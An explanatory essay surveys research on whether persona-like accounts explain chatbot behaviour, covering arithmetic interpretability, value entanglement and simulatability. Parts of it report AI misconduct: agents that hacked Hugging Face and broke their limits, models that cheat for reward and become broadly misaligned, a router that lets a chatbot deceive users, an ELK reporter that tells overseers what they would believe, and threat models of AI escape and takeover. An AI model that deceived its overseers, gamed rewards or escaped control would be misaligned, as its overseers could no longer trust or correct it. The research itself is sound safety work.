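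They also differ on what should happen when the bad data covers more subjects. Someone who gives reckless advice about medicine, money, sport and code is more likely to be reckless in general than someone who is reckless about only one of these. So if the model has learned a character, a fixed amount of bad data should do more harm when it covers more subjects. If the effect is only a side effect, spreading the data out might weaken it. Bad data on four subjects made 26.9% of answers misaligned, against an average of 15.4% for one subject, but the difference could have been due to chance. A more sensitive measure, the probability of certain misaligned answers, rose more than the separate effects could explain, but the result reversed when Nadaf measured that probability relative to well-behaved answers.

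Some of the best evidence for the persona account comes from cases without misbehaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the 19th century. A 19th-century persona can explain this answer, but a general tendency to behave badly can't. To explain it by optimisation, one would have to add that the model represents old bird names and old facts together, which is close to the claim that it represents the kind of person who would use both.

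These results show that models have internal patterns related to character, and that changing those patterns changes behaviour on many subjects. They don't establish that training works by inference about a speaker. A model could already have a pattern for "reckless speaker", and training could change it only because doing so happens to help with the training task.

### When characters blur together

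Both accounts leave open how stable the new character is. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model does not predict this. Stability matters because traits help predict behavior only if they last from one answer to the next.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) suggest that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. They had models play 100 different people and rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code, and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

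The answers also became less consistent. After the insecure training, GPT-4o's ten ratings differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of person and statement, compared with two after the secure training and none before the additional training. GPT-4o could still follow the response format, and tests of general knowledge showed no clear loss. But the harmless, secure training accounted for much of the instability. Across four model families, a measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after insecure training and 60% after secure training.

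These models were playing assigned roles, so the results don't directly measure the Assistant. They do suggest that "the model became a villain" is too simple an explanation for harmful behavior, because a model that can no longer play any role consistently may do harm that a villain's motives would not predict.

### What may lie behind the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant character explains. One extreme view is that the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. The other is that the network is like a shoggoth, an alien monster from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.

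An intermediate possibility is a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to have Alice lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob would be telling the truth, but the chatbot as a whole would be deceiving its user, and studying either character would not reveal the deception.

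In one experiment, a preference like the Assistant's appeared in text the model wrote as the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message in which a user flips a coin to choose the Assistant's next task, with heads for a probability puzzle and tails for a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 variants of the test, its pre-trained version typically gave the two outcomes nearly equal probabilities. Since the user was speaking, a model that only simulated the conversation should have treated the coin as fair. The Assistant's traits may have affected the rest of the text, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues don't think the result decides between these explanations.

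### Training for results

The persona account is most plausible when post-training rewards replies a helpful person might give. Reinforcement learning on hard tasks instead rewards whatever works. AlphaZero learned to play chess this way from random weights, so its skill cannot come from a human character. Marks and colleagues accept that, as post-training grows, language models could also develop skills that don't come from a human-like character. Their impression in early 2026 was that the persona account had not become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they had not measured this.

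Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, is more doubtful. *An Alien Mind* argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, so nobody can assume that it will extend human principles to new situations as a person would. Pachocki names the persona selection model as an example of trying to keep a model within the well-behaved part of what it learned in pre-training. This can fail because enough training on very hard objectives can teach the model to adapt its good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

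Pachocki also discusses the agents that hacked Hugging Face. They followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits on their actions. It is hard to name a trait that would have predicted this combination. Pachocki's explanation is that rewarding good behaviour works mainly in situations the training covers.

The essay reports no experiment that separates learned habits from character, and some evidence suggests that training for results can change a character, even if it also builds habits that no character explains. Wang and colleagues found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning as well. Costa and Vicente cite a study in which models that learned to cheat for reward in a developer's own training environments became misaligned more broadly. If the models had learned only a habit of cheating, it would have stayed within the tasks that rewarded it.

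### What would count against the persona account

Marks and colleagues agree that behaviour unlike that of any person or fictional character would be evidence against their account, but they can explain many apparent cases. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said the equation was incorrect, then said it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a knowledgeable assistant and did it badly, as a novelist who knows no physics might have a scientist say that water boils at 50°C. Such an error would count against their account if it had some other purpose, as it would if the novelist chose 50°C to pass a coded message to readers.

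That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the account hard to refute unless researchers commit to predictions in advance. There are so many possible characters, and the author can also make mistakes, so some combination of character and mistake will fit almost anything a chatbot does.

Inoculation prompting could be used to test this account. Researchers could write several prompts for the same harmful reply, have people judge how badly each version reflects on the speaker, and use those judgements to predict how far the misbehaviour will spread. If it spread equally far with every prompt, in models large enough to show a clear effect, the account would lose its main support. Nadaf's reversed result counts somewhat against the account, though the misalignment in that comparison was weak.

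Another possible test is whether a model pursues the same goal when it writes as the Assistant, as a villain and as a computer log. If it did, no single character would explain the goal. The coin experiment gives some evidence of something like this, but it showed only a preference for pleasant tasks, which is much less than a plan.

Researchers could also compare the character explanation with a plain list of what training rewarded. Suppose a model has learned to alter software tests that it can't pass. If it has taken on the character of a cheat, it should also lie about its sources, even when lying gains it nothing. If it has only learned which actions earn reward, it should stop cheating where cheating earned none. Whichever description predicts the model's behavior in more new cases is the better guide to its values.

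The persona account would also be doubtful if the patterns inside the network behind a chatbot's important choices had no counterpart in the pre-trained model. Minder and colleagues found that under 1% of features were new after post-training in the models they studied. Marks and colleagues, who favour the persona account, warn that this finding may overstate the support for it, because features learned from human text could be the easiest for researchers to recognise.

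### Safe behaviour without human-like motives

Chatbots could be safe even if the persona account fails. In November 2025 Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, addressed an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares expect current methods to produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives. They argue that a superintelligent AI would take over and remake the world to suit those drives, leaving nothing that people value.

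Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI motives are alien in this sense, but thinks the argument applies mainly to an AI that pursues its own long-term goals without limit. Such an AI would need almost perfect values. Developers can instead aim for one that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power. It only has to behave this way on the inputs it will receive, especially those that give it a real chance to go wrong.

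Carlsmith uses "human-like" in an unusual sense, to describe motives built from human concepts, whether or not any human has those motives. An AI devoted to paperclips as people understand them would count as human-like. Carlsmith contrasts honesty with "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. An AI that cares about schmonesty will depart from honesty in some cases, but those cases may never arise. Similarly, image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, but they still recognise cats well enough in photographs unlike those they learned from.

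The comparison works best when the AI uses the concept to sort the options it has. Finding the most cat-like image possible is a harder test, because the search tends to pick out images that the classifier wrongly rates as cat-like. The most serious reply to Carlsmith is that a capable AI with a difficult goal will search in this way. Suppose schmonesty wrongly permits one dishonest plan in a thousand. An AI that considers a single dishonest plan will almost certainly reject it. If the errors are independent, an AI that looks through 5,000 dishonest plans because honest ones earn less has a better than 99% chance of finding one that schmonesty permits.

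A reader who commented on the essay argued that an AI that cares only about reward will behave well for as long as people can control it, and may stop once it can escape. Its good record would be weak evidence of what it will do then.

Carlsmith acknowledges both problems, and adds that strange motives make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict. Human concepts would not remove the danger, though, because an AI with an ordinary human idea of honesty could still search for a way to take over without lying. Carlsmith therefore also wants to restrict what AIs can do, and to test them thoroughly before giving them dangerous opportunities. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on a superintelligence with alien motives, and hopes that AIs of intermediate ability, about as obedient as today's, can help researchers find a safer method before anyone has to do so.

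## Why a human-like account can match the behaviour and misdescribe the cause

A language model learns from text that people wrote, including their explanations of how they do things. It can therefore explain itself in human terms even when it works in some other way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

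### Two ways to add 36 and 59

Children learn to add 36 and 59 by starting with the ones. Six and nine make 15, so they write 5 and carry the 1. Then they add the tens, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, and get 95. They can't finish the tens until they know whether the ones produced a carry.

Claude used two routes at the same time. In the approximate route, features for numbers of roughly the right size led to a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which led to one for "the sum is near 92". The other route used only the last digits, going from "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to "the sum ends in 5". The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Claude had memorised the sums of single digits, as many people have, but the rest of its method was unlike the one taught in schools.

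When a user asked how it got the answer, Claude wrote, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1", and went on to the tens. The researchers also traced the answer it had given in that conversation and found the same two routes. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add through training that rewarded any method that gave the right number. Claude may have no access to its own method, so it wasn't necessarily hiding anything.

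Researchers could tell the two methods apart by changing a step inside the model, but not by checking correct sums, because both methods give the same answers. Suppose they replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 0 + 1. The school method would then have nothing to carry, so the tens would add up to 8 and the answer would be 81. The two parallel routes should instead give 91, the number near 92 that ends in 1.

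Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a citation. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which it could find by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This confirms that the model uses the memorised sum, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two methods, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1.

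Goodfire's later *A Geometric Calculator* also describes a language model doing addition in parallel steps. The model represents each number as positions on several circles and adds the positions on each circle separately. For 6 + 8, it computes that the sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10. Other circles supply the rest of the answer.

### A diamond that only looks safe

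A wrong explanation of how a sum was done does little harm, because anyone can check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers what happens when people can't check, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond.

An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and some would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake. To predict that video correctly, the AI must have worked out that someone would tamper with the camera, so its owners would like to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

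They could add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the AI's internal calculations and answers questions in words. They would train it on simple cases where people know the answer. But the training could produce either a direct translator, which puts into words what the AI has worked out about the diamond, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and says that.

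| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | The diamond | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data with reliable labels, and in those rows the reporters give the same answers. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training cases, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and scores 100%, while the direct translator scores 99%.

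The tallying and scoring rules for kidneys also agreed on nearly every past case, but a hospital could tell them apart by asking about a patient with four children. The vault's owners can't run a similar test, because nobody knows how to label the cases on which the reporters would disagree.

### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues tested ideas through a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a situation where that training would still produce a human simulator. They reject a proposal if they can conceive of one such failure, because they want a method that would keep working for AI far more capable than people.

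Some proposals try to get better labels, for example by having one person secretly tamper with the vault and then label the result. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of, and the person tampering exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will be fooled, and so will a reporter that simulates this observer. But a reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks all 100. It would label every case involving these flaws correctly and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

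AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but training an AI to explain its discoveries may cost much more than training one only to predict well. Christiano and colleagues compare a system that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why. People might instead adopt whichever picture of the world predicts best, without discovering it step by step. But that picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people couldn't use it to label anything.

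Other proposals leave the labels alone and penalise features that a human simulator is likely to have.

| Penalty for | Why it might favour the direct translator | How a human simulator might still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It doesn't need a model of how people think | Translating from a huge and alien model could be more complicated than modelling a person |
| Computing time | It can reuse conclusions the AI has already reached | Working out what a person would believe may be quick in the training cases |
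| Waiting for the predicted video | The AI may work out the theft before it works out the video | Once the thief controls the camera, what people will believe is settled, even before the theft |
| Working with many different AIs | A translation fits one AI's internals, while a simulator needs only the video | It can memorise its own AI and answer nonsense for any other |
| Inconsistent answers across cases | A simulator reports tampering only when people could see it | It can learn to look consistent too |

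Christiano and colleagues found the penalty on computing time more promising than earlier ones, because a well-chosen set of training cases might make simulation too slow to compete. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution that works in the worst case exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. Their counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not that it would fail on any AI developers are likely to build.

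The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describes one that rewards reporters whose answers differ between two worlds that look identical on camera. A human simulator sees the same video in both, so it gives the same answer. But a reporter could also earn the reward if its answers depended on the hidden facts without reporting them truthfully, so the reward doesn't guarantee honesty.

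Later work has mostly been experimental. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews studies in which a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's activations, recovered correct answers even when the model's output was wrong. It proposes training a second personality within the model to report what the model knows. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Many of the techniques tested helped an AI auditor guess the fact. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training models under evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that the models will later answer as they would for an ideal evaluator.

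These studies show that models can contain information that their answers leave out, but in the experiments with planted secrets, the researchers already knew what to look for. The problem of the vault remains unsolved, because a probe trained on statements people can check may learn to detect either what is true or what people believe, since the two coincide on those statements.

### Four tests for a human-like account

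A human-like account of a machine could be tested in four ways, each harder to pass than the last. The easiest test is whether the account predicts choices that nobody used to form it. "Claude carries the 1" passes this test on every sum that Claude gets right.

The account should also predict behaviour better than rival accounts, including simple habits and methods no person would use. "Claude carries the 1" predicts no better than any other correct method of adding, because they all give the same answers. The utility weights that Murthy and colleagues fitted to chatbots' politeness predicted better than random weights, but a rule such as "prefer hedged wording" would be a fairer comparison.

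The account should also predict the effect of a change to the prompt or the training data before anyone makes the change. The persona account has had some success here, since asking for bad behaviour in the training prompts can stop it from spreading. But another account that links the same behaviours may make the same prediction.

The hardest test of a human-like account is to find something inside the model that plays the part the account describes, alter it, and see whether the behaviour changes as the account implies. Lindsey and colleagues found an account that passes. A person completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" might think of Texas first and then of its capital. Claude answered "Austin", and the researchers found features for Texas that linked Dallas to Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Claude did go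 through Texas, but the human-like account was incomplete because Claude also had a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin.

The test is often inconclusive. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their tracing method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. In one example, Claude suggested asking a man with fatigue, mild breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain. It gave sensible reasons, including that the answer would help distinguish heart failure from other conditions. The researchers couldn't tell from the trace whether Claude had really compared the conditions.

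### When a model mixes up kinds of value

The same test applies to values. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) examined whether language models can judge the morality of an action separately from the grammar of the sentence describing it, as people can. They took 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and described each in four sentences with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of the sentences for morality and for grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

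Several open-weight models confused morality with grammar. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically faultless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water in villages. Its moral and grammar ratings correlated at 0.46. Bad grammar hardly affected moral ratings, so the influence ran mainly from morality to grammar.

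Another set of sentences mentioned an object in the background, such as a watch or a clock, and the models rated how much it was worth. Qwen's price ratings correlated much more strongly with its moral ratings of the sentences (0.73) than with the objects' actual prices. The closed models didn't confuse grammar with morality, but some of them did confuse price with morality. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, the correlation between price and moral ratings was 0.46.

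To look for the cause, Cho and colleagues used good and bad actions to find a moral direction $u$ of length 1, by the same subtraction that gave other researchers a pattern for evil. They then reversed the part of each activation $h$ that lay along this direction:

$$h' = h - 2\,(u \cdot h)\,u$$

The correlation between Qwen's moral ratings and human ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68. The correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and its grammar ratings also improved. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, did not change. Moral information had been interfering with Qwen's judgements of price and grammar, and nobody would discover this by imagining how a strict teacher rates grammar.

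Removing the moral direction without reversing it had no reliable effect, and the researchers don't know why. They also found a price direction that matched the known prices of objects well, with a correlation of 0.77 in Qwen, but reversing it didn't change the price ratings. They suspect the ratings were too inaccurate to get much worse. Whatever the reason, a pattern can track a value without the model using it.

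The comparison with people is also weaker for prices than for grammar, because Cho and colleagues used retail prices as the standard and didn't ask people to rate the objects. Some people might also rate a clock lower after reading about it in a story about fake medicine. All of these results concern ratings, so they don't show how the confusion affects a model's choices.

### Predicting what else a lesson will change

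Training a model on one value can change how it acts on others, so researchers can use this to test whether they understand its values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They trained four open-weight models on one value at a time, then tested them on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflicted.

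They measured how far each model supported a value before training ($a$) and after training on another value ($a'$), on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was

$$G = \frac{a'-a}{1-a} \ \text{ if support rose}, \qquad G = \frac{a'-a}{a} \ \text{ if it fell}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 covers half of the remaining distance to 1, so $G$ is 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 loses half of the original support, so $G$ is −0.5.

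The researchers then tried to predict these effects without using the trained models. One method assumed that values with similar written descriptions would change together, but its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the results. A better method compared a model's activations when its replies supported a value with its activations when they opposed it. Values with similar activation patterns tended to change together, with a correlation of 0.45. The most any comparison of this kind could have achieved was about 0.89, which leaves much unexplained.

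The patterns also helped predict how firmly a model would stick to its training. Liu and colleagues trained 64 versions of one model, each on a different set of six values, then inserted text that went against those values into their replies. Models whose values had similar internal patterns recovered better, with a correlation of 0.43, while similarity between the descriptions of the values made no clear difference.

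Human ideas about values may still be useful here. The poor predictions came from a program that compares wording, and nobody asked people to make their own. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Descriptions of the two traits have little in common, but someone who has seen a kind friend agree with false claims might have predicted the result. The study mainly used the internal patterns to forecast the effects of training, so it provides less evidence about whether those patterns cause the effects.

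### Language models as stand-ins for readers

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps a reader predict what the model will do next. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can, readers will expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. The explanation is precise if such expectations are right.

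GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect pork belly to be hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it was not. On yes-or-no questions, such expectations were right about 80% of the time. How often they were right was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanation, so training a model to give explanations that people like may not make its behaviour easier to predict.

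Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models instead. Chen and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the yes-or-no questions, people agreed with one another at 0.50 and with GPT-4 at 0.49, so GPT-4 was about as good a substitute as another person. However, Chen and colleagues had narrowed the task by asking only what followed logically from the explanation.

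In a later, less encouraging comparison, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Explanations raised simulated readers' accuracy by about 15 percentage points for strong models and 30 for weak ones, though these averages covered more questions and more models than the human study. On the questions that people also answered, the simulated readers' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time.

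Simulated readers may do well because they can solve the task themselves. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had them predict how another model would classify texts, for example by a person's profession. The other model had misclassified half of the test texts, so a reader who always gave the correct category would score 50%. Without any explanations, given only a task description and the category names, simulated readers scored above 70% on several datasets. They must have predicted at least 40% of the other model's mistakes, since $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

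Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1" makes it harder for a reader to solve the task directly, but it also favours explanations that reveal what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues wrote a dummy explanation that revealed which label meant "surgeon" but contained nothing about how the model worked. It scored higher than every genuine method they tested. They recommend including such a dummy in any comparison of this kind, along with several different simulated readers.

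Whether an explanation seems to help can depend on the reader. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models trained to explain their behaviour gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. These explanations helped weak simulated readers but made strong ones less accurate.

Simulated readers may be more useful for ranking types of explanation than for measuring how much each one helps. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) used seven language models and reproduced most of one human study's conclusions. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) adapted five human studies for 14 models, whose rankings had an average correlation of 0.65 with the human ones. But three of the studies ranked only three options, and a random order of three has a positive correlation with the correct order half the time. Kenny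 and colleagues want simulated readers to supplement human studies, and warn that similar conclusions don't show that people and models reach them in similar ways.

### Explaining people without neuroscience

People explain one another's behaviour every day without knowing anything about neurons. They can say, for example, that a friend took an umbrella because she expected rain. It might therefore seem unfair to demand more from a human-like account of a chatbot's behaviour.

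Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, but one that no reader can use. A good account can therefore leave out most of the machinery. "Claude thought of Texas" omits billions of multiplications but correctly identifies a step that led to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances. A doctor might ask the same question because these symptoms suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active in Claude, although the prompt never used the word. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude instead suggested asking about appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. This result shows that an explanation in a doctor's terms was right about the main cause of Claude's original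 suggestion.

Everyday explanations of people are also claims about causes. If the friend took the umbrella because she expected rain, she would probably have left it at home after a better forecast. "Claude carried the 1" is a similar claim about a step in the calculation, and the traced routes contain no such step. The claim is harmless to a user who only wants the sum, but it would mislead a developer who relied on it to fix errors in Claude's arithmetic.

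Everyday psychology also relies on similarities between people. Someone who sees a colleague add two numbers on paper can guess the method, because both probably learned it at school. A language model may have learned a different method for the same task, and it may mix up things that people keep separate. An editor puzzled by the low grammar scores Qwen gave some sentences would look for mistakes in the sentences, and would have little reason to suspect that the scores depended on whether the people described behaved well.

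The argument is weakest when people want to rely on a machine in situations they can't check. In the vault example, a human simulator gives sensible answers in every case its owners understand, so they would have good everyday grounds for calling it honest. People can deceive each other this way too, but a friend hasn't been through training that rewards whatever answer an observer would believe. If a chatbot recommends who should get a kidney, the description "it cares about families" may be enough to guess its choice between two ordinary patients. But a hospital that wants to change how much the chatbot cares about families, or to trust it with patients unlike any in the records, would need to know whether anything inside it functions as that concern.
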